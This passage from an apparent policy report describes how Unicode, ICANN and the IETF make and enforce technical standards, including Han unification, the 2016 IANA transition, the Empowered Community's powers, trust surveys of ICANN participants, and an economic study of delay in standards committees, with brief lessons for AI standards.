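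Anyone can propose a script for the Unicode Standard. For example, Abdoulaye and Ibrahima Barry, two brothers in Guinea, invented Adlam as teenagers in 1989 to write Fulani, a West African language. People taught it to one another and copied out books by hand, but they could not easily send a text message in it. A proposal must show each character's shape, name and behaviour, such as whether the writing runs from right to left, and include evidence that people use the script. A working group of script specialists reviews the proposal, often asks for changes and makes a recommendation to the technical committee. Adlam entered the standard in version 9.0, in 2016.

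Emoji proposals follow a similar route but are judged by different criteria. The proposer fills in a form, usually with figures on how often people search for the thing depicted, and argues that no existing emoji will do. A separate working group rejects brands, deities and specific living people, among other things, and favours images with more than one use. The technical committee makes the final choice, and Apple, Google and other companies then draw their own versions.

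New characters also need approval outside the consortium. Since the two character sets merged in the early 1990s, the consortium and ISO have kept Unicode's characters and codes identical to those in an international standard, ISO/IEC 10646. National standards bodies vote on additions to that standard. A country that cannot afford $50,000 for consortium membership can therefore object through its national body, and the two committees have to settle their differences before the character is final in both standards. This takes time, but it gives governments a say that the consortium's membership rules do not.

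### The argument over Han characters

The most bitter dispute about Unicode concerned Han characters, the characters of Chinese origin used to write Chinese, Japanese and sometimes Korean. The same character can look slightly different in each country. The character for "bone", 骨, has nine strokes in mainland China and ten in Japan, because a small corner near the top faces the other way. Unicode's designers had to decide whether these were two characters or one character in two styles.

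Specialists from China, Japan, Korea and elsewhere compared the existing national codes for Chinese characters and gave one code to characters that had the same origin and basic structure. The first merged list, in 1992, had 20,902 characters. If a national standard already gave two variants separate codes, the specialists kept them separate so that people could convert old files to Unicode and back without losing anything.

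Many Japanese users and engineers objected. A file that contains only Unicode characters does not show whether 骨 should have its Chinese or its Japanese form, so some characters may look foreign to a Japanese reader. The problem is worse for people whose family names use an unusual variant. Masataka Ohta, a Japanese computer scientist, argued in a 1995 IETF document that the merged code was of little practical use without added information about language. Critics also saw a double standard, because the Latin A, the Greek Α and the Cyrillic А look the same, yet each has its own code. The companies that had started the project to merge East Asian characters were also largely American.

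Supporters of Han unification replied that the shape of a character is a matter for fonts. English and German readers once used very different styles of printed letter without needing two alphabets. Separate codes would have made searching harder, since a search for the Japanese 骨 would have missed the Chinese one. Supporters also noted that older standards had already separated Latin, Greek and Cyrillic, and that Japan's own national code merged many variants. East Asian specialists, including Japanese ones, had drawn up the merged list.

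Unicode's designers also merged Han characters to save space. They had originally planned for only 65,536 codes, and Han characters could have used up most of them. In 1996 they raised the limit to more than a million, which removed that reason for merging, but by then separating the characters would have broken existing text. The consortium later added invisible codes that let writers request a particular variant, and web authors can specify a page's language. These methods work when software supports them.

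The supporters had the better case on searching and conversion, but the critics were right that plain text lost information some readers cared about. Better engineering alone could not have settled the dispute, because people disagreed about what the code should preserve. Developers of content provenance standards face similar choices about what information to keep when someone edits a picture.

### Codes that never change

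In 1996 the Unicode Consortium assigned new codes to all 6,656 Korean syllables in its standard to make room for the complete modern set of 11,172. Any file that used the old codes would become gibberish under the new version. François Yergeau wrote in a 1998 IETF standard that the official excuse was that no such files existed, which he thought was probably true but impossible to prove. Engineers called the episode the "Korean mess", and the committees involved promised never to make such a change again.

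The promise is now a formal policy. The Unicode Consortium's *Stability Policy for the Unicode Standard* forbids moving or removing a character once it has a code, though the committee can discourage people from using it. The consortium's draft from 2000, *Unicode policies on the stability of character encodings*, already contained this rule and another that forbade changes to a character's official name. Both rules apply from version 2.0, which moved the Korean syllables.

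Unicode's rule against changing character names has preserved at least one spelling mistake. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode 稳定性策略* notes that the official name of character FE18, a bracket used in vertical East Asian text, ends in "BRAKCET". The consortium lists the correct spelling as an alias instead of correcting the name, because a correction would break any programs that look up the character by the old spelling.

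Keeping a typing error does little harm compared with the problems the policy prevents. Software computes the domain ending xn--h2brj9c from the four code numbers of भारत. If the consortium gave one of those letters a different number, the same word typed on a new phone would produce a different ending, which might not exist or might belong to someone else. A promise like this is most useful when many people have stored an identifier and no one can find all the copies. It is less attractive for a young technology, because it makes early mistakes permanent. The consortium broke compatibility in its first versions and made the promise only after it had learned from them.

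### ICANN's supporting organisations and committees

ICANN's structure is more complex, partly because it has to satisfy groups with opposing interests in the same names. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), three supporting organisations develop policy. One deals with IP addresses, another with country domain endings, and the third, the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), with endings such as .com and .org. Four advisory committees bring in governments, ordinary users, security specialists and the operators of the root servers.

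ICANN's board has sixteen voting members. The supporting organisations choose six, the users' committee chooses one, a nominating committee chooses eight, and the chief executive holds the remaining seat. The governments' committee sends a representative who may speak but not vote.

ICANN's bylaws limit it to coordinating names, numbers and related records. It may not regulate the content of websites or compete with the registries and registrars that its policies affect. The bylaws also state that it has no regulatory authority from any government. However, nobody can challenge a contract that was in force on 1 October 2016, or a renewal of that contract, on the ground that it exceeds ICANN's mission.

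A policy for generic endings goes through these steps:

1. The board, the GNSO's council or an advisory committee asks for a report on the issue. ICANN's *Annex A* to the bylaws makes this report compulsory.
2. The council decides whether to begin. If it does, a working group drafts recommendations and asks the public for comments.
3. The council votes on the final recommendations.
4. ICANN gives at least 21 days' public notice before the board acts and lets people comment and reply to one another. If the policy affects public policy concerns, ICANN also asks for the governments' opinion.
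5. The board votes and publishes its reasons, along with how each director voted.

The council's members sit in two houses. One has seven votes and consists mainly of registries and registrars. The other has thirteen and consists mainly of business and noncommercial users. ICANN (2015) defined a supermajority as two-thirds of each house, or three-fourths of one house and a majority of the other. Five votes in the smaller house and nine in the larger are enough, as are four and ten. Four no votes in the smaller house always block a supermajority, so the registries and registrars can prevent one for a policy that would bind them.

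If a recommendation has supermajority support, the board can reject it only by a vote of more than two-thirds of its members, which means eleven of the sixteen directors. Like the IETF's leadership, the board can send a proposal back more easily than it can write its own.

Governments can't make ICANN's decisions, but they have more influence than an ordinary commenter. If their committee gives advice and no government formally objects to it, the board can reject it only if at least 60 percent of directors (ten) vote to do so. The board must then try to find a solution that both sides can accept. If even one government formally objects, the advice loses this special status.

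### How contracts make a policy binding

ICANN can require companies to follow its policies because they sign contracts with it. A registry needs a contract to run a generic domain ending, and a registrar needs one to sell names under it. In these contracts, the companies agree to follow existing policies and certain future ones. The contracts list the subjects that future policies can cover, and prices are not among them, so the companies know roughly what they are agreeing to.

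The chain of contracts extends to ordinary customers. Suppose someone registers a domain that closely imitates a bakery's trademark and uses it to collect the bakery's orders. ICANN's contract with the registrar requires every customer contract to include a dispute policy that ICANN adopted in 1999. The bakery can therefore take its complaint to an arbitration panel, even though it has no contract with ICANN and no parliament had to pass a law. If the panel orders a transfer, the registrar must hand over the name unless the customer goes to court within ten business days.

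The same contracts also fund ICANN. Registrars pay it roughly 20 US cents for each year of a registration, and registries pay separate fees. Companies accept the fees and rules because ICANN controls entry to the one root zone that nearly everyone uses. A registry that loses its contract can lose its domain ending, and a registrar can lose the right to sell generic names. ICANN's policies for generic names do not bind country registries such as NIXI.

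People who think ICANN has broken its own rules can ask the board to reconsider or take the case to an independent panel. ICANN's participants also gained powers over the board in 2016. ICANN's written safeguards can be revised, however. According to CADE's *ICANN opens consultation on bylaw changes affecting oversight of key internet functions*, ICANN has sought comments on changing how it reviews its technical functions and on temporarily modifying some of its mandatory reviews.

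ICANN could also lose the work of keeping the central records. Its bylaws provide for regular reviews of the affiliate that maintains the root zone and for a process that could move the work to another operator. The IETF has a separate agreement from 2000 about the lists of protocol numbers, and either side can end it with six months' notice. A record-keeper has a reason to serve its customers well if it knows they can leave and take the records with them.

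### The rules side by side

| | IETF | Unicode Consortium | ICANN (generic endings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Anyone, as an individual | Anyone may propose; paying members vote | Anyone may comment; organised groups choose the council |
| Who decides | Chairs judge rough consensus; the IESG approves | Technical committee, in step with ISO | GNSO council, then the board |
| What makes the result binding | Nothing; companies choose to use it | Nothing formal; software that departs from it garbles text | Contracts with registries and registrars |
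| Who pays | Internet Society, sponsors and people who attend meetings | Members and donors | Registries and registrars, and so their customers |
| Who hears appeals | Area directors, the IESG, then the IAB | No independent panel; countries can object through ISO | The board, then an independent panel |

A body's funding may affect its independence. Evan (2026), a participant on an ICANN mailing list for North American users, admired the IETF for running on one-eleventh of ICANN's budget without depending financially on the technologies it defines. That independence is only partial, because the Internet Society's .org income gives the IETF an indirect interest in the domain business. Still, no registry can punish an IETF working group by withholding a fee.

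### Where practice may differ

Rules that let anyone join a mailing list treat a company's full-time standards engineer and an unpaid volunteer alike. They don't indicate how many people read the list or who pays them to, and only participation records can show how much the difference between paid and unpaid participants matters.

The rules also leave a good deal to judgement. An IETF chair has to decide when an objection has been properly answered. Two ICANN boards could reach opposite decisions while conscientiously following the bylaws, under which the board must "duly" take government advice into account and should balance different interests while avoiding capture.

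People sometimes dispute whether a body followed its rules. According to the NCSG, the group that represents noncommercial users, the GNSO's council preferred one approach to protecting trademarks in new domain endings, but ICANN's staff adopted a broader one. The NCSG argued that this bypassed the process in the bylaws. The NCSG was a party to the dispute, so its account cannot settle who was right, but it shows that a detailed procedure for making policy leaves room to argue about what counts as policy and what counts as carrying it out.

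Small changes in wording can also cause disputes. Under the IETF's 1998 rules, participants must resolve disputes by "open review and discussion". The new draft calls for open review and, "where appropriate", open discussion. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer, objected on the group's mailing list that this weakened the duty and went beyond the group's charter, which was to merge existing documents. Eliot Lear, another participant, replied that the flexibility was already in the 1996 rules, and Bernstein answered that Lear was citing a passage about a different situation. The exchange is public, which is to the IETF's credit, but an outsider who read only the finished rules would not learn that the wording had been disputed.

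### Features to test

Eight features of these rules might be useful for AI standards. Each has its own condition for success, which evidence from practice can support or undermine:

- Open participation with a public record helps if people outside the largest companies have the time to use it, or at least to check what the companies did.
- Rough consensus needs disputes that technical argument can settle, and chairs whom both sides trust to judge the answers.
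- Implementation before standardisation requires companies to build and test competing products early, without making it too expensive to change them afterwards.
- A narrow mandate works if people can separate the technical question from the political one.
- Permanent stability promises suit identifiers that strangers will store for decades. They are risky while designers are still discovering their mistakes.
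- Enforcement by contract depends on control of something that companies cannot easily get elsewhere, as ICANN controls entry to the root zone.
- Independent review needs someone with enough distance to be fair, enough knowledge to understand the dispute and enough power to undo a decision.
- A replaceable record-keeper is a real safeguard only if the records are portable and another organisation could take over without interrupting the service.

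## How the US government gave up oversight of internet naming

ICANN used to manage the root zone and perform the other IANA functions under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The NTIA had to authorise every change to the root zone. When the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016, oversight passed to ICANN's own participants. Governments rarely give up such power, so supporters of multistakeholder governance often cite this handover, known as the IANA transition, as proof that their model works.

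### One change to the root zone

Suppose NIXI, which runs .in, wants to replace one of its six servers. The root zone lists them, so it has to change too. IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process* (2013) sets out the steps that IANA's staff take:

1. NIXI submits the change online, and the staff check that the request is complete and clear.
2. They test the new server against the technical requirements.
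3. They ask the contact people on record for .in to confirm the change.
4. They look for special legal obligations. If the request would in effect give .in to a new manager, it needs a much fuller assessment.
5. They repeat the technical tests, in case something has broken in the meantime.

Before October 2016, the request then went to a US government agency, NTIA, which described its role in a set of slides (NTIA, 2014). ICANN's system sent NTIA a digitally signed email that listed the old and new servers and certified that ICANN had followed its procedures. NTIA checked that the email had come securely, contained the standard information and the certification, and asked for authorisation. It then authorised Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone file, to make the change. In November 2014, NTIA received 47 requests to change servers, 30 to change contact details, and 22 to create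 or reassign endings, and it answered them all within 24 hours.

Since October 2016, the request has gone directly from IANA's staff to Verisign. NIXI would hardly notice the difference.

Verisign and ICANN tested the shorter route before anyone relied on it. Their *Root Zone Administrator Proposal Related to the IANA Functions Stewardship Transition* (2015) proposed running a copy of the system without NTIA for three months, and restarting the three months if the two systems produced an unexplained difference. The test ran from 6 April to 5 July 2016. According to the *Verisign/ICANN Final Report on Parallel Testing of Post-Transition Root Zone Management System* (2016), all 208 requests produced identical root zone files. NTIA apparently approved every change, since a refusal would have made the files differ.

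NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) called the agency's role "limited and clerical in nature". That fairly describes its checks, but NTIA also chose who got the IANA contract. In March 2012 it cancelled a tender because no bid, including ICANN's, met its requirements. ICANN had to bid again and won the contract that July. When the government left, the clerical checks were easy to remove, but ICANN's participants had to replace the threat of losing the contract.

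### Why the government let go

The US government had always said that its role was temporary. The Commerce Department planned, in a policy statement known as the White Paper (Federal Register, 1998), to hand the management of names and addresses to a new private corporation. It hoped to finish before 2000 and set 30 September 2000 as an "outside" date. It also argued that neither national governments nor intergovernmental organisations should take part in that management, although countries would keep authority over their own country-code domains.

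ICANN became the new corporation, but the government missed its final deadline for giving up oversight by sixteen years. NTIA signed contracts with ICANN for the IANA functions in 2000, 2001, 2003, 2006 and 2012, all at no cost to the government. The government loosened its control in other ways. In 2009 it signed the Affirmation of Commitments with ICANN, which agreed to let its participants regularly review its accountability, the security of the DNS, competition among domain endings and the records of who holds each domain.

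Other governments disliked having to depend on an American agency for changes to their own country's domain ending. The UN held a World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. In Geneva, governments agreed that management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", but they could not agree on who should do it. In Tunis, the summit declared that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility" for international internet governance, which was hard to reconcile with the US government's contract with ICANN.

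The Tunis text was a compromise, however, and the United States kept its contract. The text acknowledged that existing arrangements had worked well and called for "enhanced cooperation" among governments on public policy, but not on day-to-day technical matters. It also asked the UN to set up the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where governments, companies and civil society could discuss policy without making binding decisions.

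In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how widely the agency monitored internet traffic. This surveillance had nothing to do with the root zone, since approving a change of server does not let anyone read email, but it made the United States look like a poor choice of neutral guardian. That October, the heads of ten technical organisations, including ICANN, the IETF and the five regional registries that distribute IP addresses, met in Uruguay. Their *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (W3C, 2013) expressed strong concern that surveillance had damaged users' trust and called for faster "globalization of ICANN and IANA functions". In *The core Internet institutions abandon the US Government*, Mueller (2013) described the statement as the start of a break with three decades of American dominance.

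NTIA announced on 14 March 2014 that it intended to leave, and it asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan. The plan needed broad support and had to meet four conditions:

- It had to support and enhance the multistakeholder model.
- It had to keep the DNS secure and stable.
- It had to meet the needs of those who used the IANA functions.
- It had to keep the internet open.

NTIA also said that it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental body.

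NTIA attributed the timing to ICANN's greater maturity and to growing international support for the multistakeholder model, and did not mention Snowden. Its plan to give up oversight was older than his disclosures, but it had remained unfinished under three presidents, and the announcement came five months after the Montevideo statement. The disclosures probably affected the timing more than the goal.

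Many people who disagreed about internet governance welcomed the announcement. Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, noted that a single government's role had caused concern for more than a decade, even if that government had not been very "hands-on". UN officials called the decision a major step towards multilateral governance, according to Scoop's *UN Officials Applaud United States Intent to Transition Oversight* (2014), although NTIA had just ruled out an intergovernmental replacement.

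### Three proposals and a new affiliate

NTIA left the drafting to others but kept the right to reject the result. In September 2014 a coordination group asked for three proposals, one each from the communities that relied on IANA's records of protocols, numbers and names. These communities already made their own policies and dealt with IANA's staff directly, so they knew which parts of the service they needed.

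The IETF, which wrote the protocol proposal, wanted to change very little, since it could already end its agreement with ICANN. It asked ICANN to acknowledge that the protocol records were in the public domain and to help minimize disruption if another operator took over. The regional address registries proposed a service contract with ICANN and a committee to help review ICANN's work.

The names community had a harder problem, because much of it was organised inside ICANN and had no separate body that could hire or dismiss ICANN. It proposed a new legal entity, which became Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), to maintain the root zone records under a contract with ICANN. This separated the organisation that makes policy for names from the one that carries it out. A small committee of customers would monitor PTI's performance, and a wider group would review it periodically. If PTI performed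 badly and other remedies failed, the names community could have the work moved to another operator.

PTI is legally separate from ICANN, but the separation is fairly weak in practice because ICANN controls and funds PTI. Its main value is that a future operator could take over a defined set of tasks without first breaking up ICANN. A separate agreement covers Verisign's part of the work. According to ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Agreement (RZMA)*, a consensus process among ICANN's participants can require a change of maintainer after three years. Nobody has used that right, and Verisign announced on CircleID that it and ICANN had renewed the agreement.

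The coordination group checked that the three proposals were compatible and met NTIA's conditions, then unanimously supported the combined plan. Alissa Cooper, an engineer who represented the IETF in the group, testified that the group had set itself the single goal of delivering a proposal. It did not try to settle every complaint about ICANN.

### The Empowered Community

A different working group addressed the complaints about ICANN's board. The names community had made its proposal conditional on stronger controls over the board, because NTIA would no longer be able to threaten ICANN with the loss of its contract. To provide those controls, the working group designed the Empowered Community, a body under California law that can overrule the board on certain matters and go to court if the board ignores it.

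The Empowered Community has five members, which the bylaws call decisional participants. They are ICANN's three supporting organisations, the users' committee and the governments' committee. The other two advisory committees have no vote.

Suppose the users' committee thinks that ICANN's new budget spends too little on security. It can petition to reject the budget, but at least one of the other four participants must support the petition. If one does, ICANN holds a public forum where the board and the community try to reach an agreement. The participants then have 21 days to decide. Rejecting the budget takes votes from four of the five, so if the governments' committee abstains, all of the other four must vote to reject it.

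The working group also made it harder to change ICANN's most important rules. The board can amend ordinary bylaws with a two-thirds vote, and the change stands unless the Empowered Community rejects it. For "fundamental" bylaws, which cover matters such as the Empowered Community and the reviews of PTI, the board needs a three-quarters vote and the community's approval. After NTIA left, ICANN therefore had more written constraints than before, though people inside ICANN would have to enforce them.

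### Two years of work and a last-minute lawsuit

ICANN delivered the plan on 10 March 2016, almost exactly two years after the announcement. NTIA counted more than 26,000 working hours, 33,000 mailing-list messages, and 600 meetings and calls, or about 45 messages a day and six meetings a week. The figure for working hours is probably too low, because it averages 43 hours per meeting, and thirty people on a ninety-minute call would use all of that before reading any messages. ICANN also spent tens of millions of dollars, much of it on lawyers. It could afford this because it had a steady income from domain fees, which a new standards group would not have.

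Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans in Congress opposed the plan, arguing that authoritarian governments would gain influence over ICANN and use it to restrict speech. In a letter to Cruz and other members, NTIA (2016) acknowledged that Congress had barred it from spending money on the handover before the end of September 2016, and that a Senate committee had told it to review any proposal thoroughly. In June, NTIA concluded from its review that the plan met all the agency's conditions.

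On 28 September, three days before the handover, the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued to stop it. They argued that the government was giving away public property without permission from Congress and putting free speech at risk. NTIA argued that Congress had never made it responsible for the DNS, and that an agency could stop buying a service it no longer needed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that the root zone file was probably not government property. On 30 September, a federal judge in Texas refused to block the handover, and the contract expired that night. He ruled only on the states' emergency request, so the case did not settle whether the government needed Congress's permission.

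Cruz's prediction looks wrong so far. The governments' committee still only gives advice, and ICANN is still barred from regulating what websites contain. The committee gained the 60 percent rule, which makes its advice harder for the board to reject. But the bylaws stop the committee from voting when the rest of the community wants to challenge a board decision that followed the committee's advice.

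### How the community has used its powers

The Empowered Community has mostly approved changes that its members already supported. It first used its powers to approve a new board committee, a step that the trade site Domain Incite called largely symbolic in *Empowered Community makes first symbolic exercise of power*. The site's later article on the proposed sale of the .org registry, *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*, said that the community's only real functions since the handover had been to approve board appointments and "rubber-stamp the budget".

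Use of the main powers up to mid-2026 was as follows:

| Power | Participants needed, out of five | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to fundamental bylaws | Three | Several times, most recently in July 2026 |
| Reject a change to ordinary bylaws | Three | A petition failed in June 2026 |
| Start a binding independent review | Three | No known use |
| Remove a single director | Three, in NTIA's summary | No known use |
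| Reject a budget | Four | No known use |
| Remove the whole board | Four | No known use |
| Reject a board decision on the IANA reviews | Four | No known use |

The approved changes have been fairly modest. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2023) covered the bylaws on reviewing PTI and on moving its work elsewhere. A notice from January 2025 dealt with ICANN's complaint procedures, which the board wanted to adjust for a new grant programme. In the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026), the participants accepted a longer interval between PTI reviews and let customer committee members send alternates. The committee has only four members and could not hold a valid meeting if one was absent.

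When NTIA left, ICANN wrote the regular reviews from the 2009 Affirmation into its bylaws so that they would continue without a government requiring them. On 3 May 2026 the board approved a bylaw that would temporarily pause these reviews and allow ICANN to redesign them, according to the Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026). Because this was a change to the ordinary bylaws, it would stand unless the community rejected it. ALAC, the users' committee, objected in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), sent on 1 June. The petition needed the support of one other participant by 9 June, but none supported it, and the Empowered Community Administration (2026) closed the case.

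The other participants may have thought the pause was sensible, since ICANN's reviews take a lot of volunteers' time. Or they may have had doubts but not enough time or interest to act on them in a week. The board was still able to suspend a safeguard that dated from the transition, over the objection of the committee that represents ordinary users.

At a public forum that June, the veteran participant Avri Doria said she had been part of several unsuccessful appeals to the Empowered Community but was "very happy to see that the mechanisms exist" (ICANN, 2026). She was speaking about a routine change that had gone through every stage as planned. The procedure clearly works when people agree, but nobody has yet used it to defeat the board on something the board badly wanted.

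The lack of rejected budgets and dismissed directors may mean that the threat is strong and the board avoids provoking it, or that the threat is weak and everyone knows it would fail. To tell which, we would need to know how often the board dropped a plan because it expected a petition, and the public notices do not record that.

### What governments did next

In December 2025, the UN reviewed the twenty years since Tunis. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and agreed that internet governance must remain global and multistakeholder. This wording was more favorable to the multistakeholder model than the Tunis text, which had called for "multilateral" management. But they also reaffirmed the Tunis provisions on enhanced cooperation, which governments that want a larger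 role can still cite.

The agreement nearly collapsed, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, a sympathetic account of the negotiations. Governments challenged 55 of the 127 paragraphs in a late draft. Some wanted a separate track within the forum for governments to negotiate recommendations, but had to settle for a dialogue among governments that everyone else could join. China and the G77, a large group of developing countries, complained that the text did not enhance the role of governments. Companies, engineers and civil society groups could comment on drafts but were not allowed into the final negotiations, even as silent observers.

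The United States had also become less dependable. It objected to passages on gender, climate and the UN's development goals, and indicated it might call for a vote. Leading American technology organisations wrote to the State Department in support of the forum and the multistakeholder approach. The United States eventually let the text pass without a vote and said it still supported that approach.

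The WSIS+20 outcome was a decent result for ICANN. CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance* reports that a coalition of technical bodies called it an important affirmation. The transition probably helped, because governments could no longer complain about an American agency approving changes to the root zone. But the broader disagreement over how much power governments should have remains, and the transition was never likely to resolve it.

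### Who oversees ICANN now

The strongest evidence that the transition succeeded is operational. The root zone kept working, no rival root replaced it, and no government took over. Cooper and her colleagues also got groups with very different interests to agree on a detailed plan within two years, which is quick for a constitutional change affecting the whole internet.

Critics are more concerned with accountability. When NTIA made its announcement, Mueller warned that ICANN, like any organisation, wanted more autonomy and would need "countervailing forces" to keep it in check (CircleID, 2014). Those forces now come from within ICANN. BTW Media points out that the Empowered Community gives legal powers to selected institutions but no general vote to internet users. CircleID's opinion piece *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage* argues more broadly that internet bodies mistake participation for legitimacy.

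The critics are right that the people who can overrule ICANN's board are mostly people who already attend its meetings, and that some of them run businesses that depend on its contracts. A shopkeeper in Delhi who has a .com domain pays towards ICANN's budget but cannot vote to reject it. A general vote would also have problems. ICANN let internet users elect five directors online in 2000 and soon abandoned the experiment. The old system did not represent the shopkeeper either, because NTIA answered only to the US government.

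"Insiders" is also a slightly misleading word for groups that often want opposite things. Registries, trademark owners, users and governments are unlikely to conspire against the public on every issue. But their differences also make oversight harder, because the Empowered Community needs three or four groups to agree before it can do anything, whereas NTIA could put pressure on ICANN by itself. Replacing NTIA with the Empowered Community reduces the risk that one country will abuse its position, but it makes a determined board harder to stop. Independent review panels provide another check, and their rulings are better evidence of how ICANN behaves under challenge.

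### What the transition depended on

One successful handover proves that a handover is possible, but not that the multistakeholder design kept the root zone stable. The same staff kept the records before and after, Verisign published the same file, and the system had also been stable under the US contract. No treaty organisation took over a second root zone in 2016, so we cannot compare the results. The most important safeguard, the right to move the work away from PTI, has not had a real test because PTI has not failed.

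The handover was possible partly because NTIA's function was narrow. NTIA checked whether ICANN had followed a procedure. It did not decide which countries deserved a domain ending or what people could publish, so nobody had to settle those questions before it could leave. A register of AI agents might be similarly narrow if it only recorded who had registered each agent. If the people running it also had to decide which agents were safe, its overseers would have much more to argue about.

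The United States was also the only overseer, and it wanted to leave. It could set the conditions, reject a bad plan and let the contract expire without asking other governments to sign anything. The talks in 2025 suggest that the handover would have been much harder if every government had needed to approve the details. The closest parallel in AI is a company that hands its own agent protocol to a foundation, since a single owner can decide to give up control. Rules that several governments or rival companies already control would be harder to transfer this way.

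Finally, the service already worked. IANA's staff had years of experience, customers knew what they needed, and domain fees covered the costs. Verisign and ICANN could test the new arrangement by comparing its files line by line with those from the old one. Anyone who sets up a new identity system for AI agents will have no such files to compare against, and will have to find out whether the service works while deciding who should oversee it.

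## Surveys and participation records: who takes part and who trusts the result

Insiders oversee ICANN, and how much this matters depends on whether they want different things from other internet users and how they use their influence. Researchers have surveyed trust in ICANN and measured how commercial interests affect the IETF. ICANN and the Unicode Consortium also publish some records of who takes part.

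### Who trusts ICANN

The most thorough survey is by Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*. Between October 2018 and July 2019, their team interviewed 529 people active in internet governance. They included all 30 people who had sat on ICANN's board from 2015 to 2018, 132 of the 182 staff members invited, and 305 of the 741 randomly chosen participants in ICANN's policy work who were invited. The other 62 were "informed outsiders", who worked on internet governance but did not take part in ICANN.

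The interviewers asked people to rate their confidence in how ICANN currently worked on a scale where 0 was very low, 2 was moderate and 4 was very high. The average was 3.11 among staff, 3.00 among board members, 2.45 among participants and 2.18 among the informed outsiders.

Confidence in ICANN therefore falls with distance from its centre. People may come to trust it as they learn how it works, or those who distrust it may give up and leave. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Jongen and Scholte did not set out to do so. Interviews with people who have stopped attending would help.

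They also asked about other bodies:

| Body | ICANN insiders | Informed outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional registries for IP addresses | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Internet Governance Forum | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Own national government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Jongen and Scholte point out that confidence was highest in the bodies where governments had the least power. This is weak evidence for the multistakeholder model because most respondents had chosen to spend their time in such a body. The informed outsiders were regulars at the Internet Governance Forum and rated it well above ICANN, which suggests that people prefer the institution they attend.

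Regional differences among insiders were modest but unexpected. Confidence averaged 2.83 in East, Southeast and South Asia and 2.72 in sub-Saharan Africa, but 2.51 in North America and 2.42 in Europe. It was lowest in Russia and Central Asia, at 2.05, though few people from there took part. Europeans and North Americans form a large majority at ICANN's meetings, so the regions with the most participants did not have the highest confidence. ICANN has spent heavily since 2012 on involving other regions, and Jongen and Scholte suggest that this may have raised confidence there. The spending may also have attracted people who already liked ICANN, since those who see little value in its meetings are unlikely to apply for travel grants.

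The survey found little difference between interest groups. Civil society averaged 2.39, domain companies 2.45 and governments 2.58. Registries and registrars do not seem as pleased with ICANN as one might expect if they ran it for their own benefit.

Jongen and Scholte also used a separate survey of 860 leaders in politics, business, research, the media and civil society. Most came from six countries, and respondents did not need to know anything about the internet. Almost half could not or did not give an opinion of ICANN. The rest gave it an average of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, which put it fifth among fourteen global institutions, just ahead of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. Leaders in the United States gave it 1.93, while those in South Africa gave it 1.29 and those in the Philippines 1.27. The favorable scores from African and Asian insiders therefore do not show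 what influential people in those regions think of ICANN.

Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public because they judged that too few people had heard of ICANN. They were probably right, but the omission limits what anyone can claim about ICANN's legitimacy. Good results alone do not seem to earn trust. The root zone works equally well for people who never attend ICANN meetings, yet they trust ICANN less than attendees do or have no view of it.

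High trust would not rule out capture either, because people can be content with a body that serves them at someone else's expense. Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, found no relationship between how unequal participants thought ICANN was and how legitimate they thought it was. Participants favored greater equality in principle, but gave more weight to other things, such as ICANN's purpose, procedures and performance.

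### Why commercial standards take longer

The IETF keeps unusually complete records of what it has done, and such records are often more informative than opinions about a body. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) used these records to test whether standards take longer when companies have more to gain from winning. The figures below come from the 2010 manuscript, which was published in the American Economic Review in 2012.

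In the bargaining models of Farrell and his colleagues, firms hold out until one gives way. Simcoe's model is more realistic because designs improve while the committee argues, which makes some delay useful, and a firm can offer concessions to win its rivals' consent.

Suppose two firms have rival designs for a message format. The better one is worth 10 to each firm, and its owner gains another 4 because it won't have to rebuild its products. If they wait a month, the best available design will improve by 0.5 on average, and each firm has an even chance of owning it. But another month of meetings costs each firm 1. They should settle now, because together they would get 24, compared with an expected 23 next month. But the firm with the worse design would rather wait, because it would get 10 today and expects 11.5 next month.

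The owner of the better design can try to buy its rival's consent. Settling now is worth 2.5 more to the owner than waiting, so it would pay the 1.5 that the rival wants. But standards bodies discourage cash payments, partly for fear of antitrust law, so firms offer technical compromises or patent licences instead. These are often worth less to the rival than what the owner gives up. If a concession is worth half as much to the rival, the owner must give up 3 to deliver 1.5. That is more than the 2.5 it would gain by settling, so it refuses and the negotiations continue.

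In the model, delays are longer when winning brings larger private gains, and when concessions are an inefficient way to compensate the loser. If there are no private gains, or if concessions compensate the loser as efficiently as cash, the committee stops at the right time.

To test this, Simcoe collected the drafts submitted to IETF working groups from 1993 to 2003 and studied the 2,601 that their authors revised at least once. He measured commercial interest with his "suit-to-beard" ratio. For each draft, he took the email domains that appeared on the group's mailing list in the previous year and calculated the percentage that ended in .com or .net. Across the IETF, the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50 percent in 1993 to more than 80 percent in 2001.

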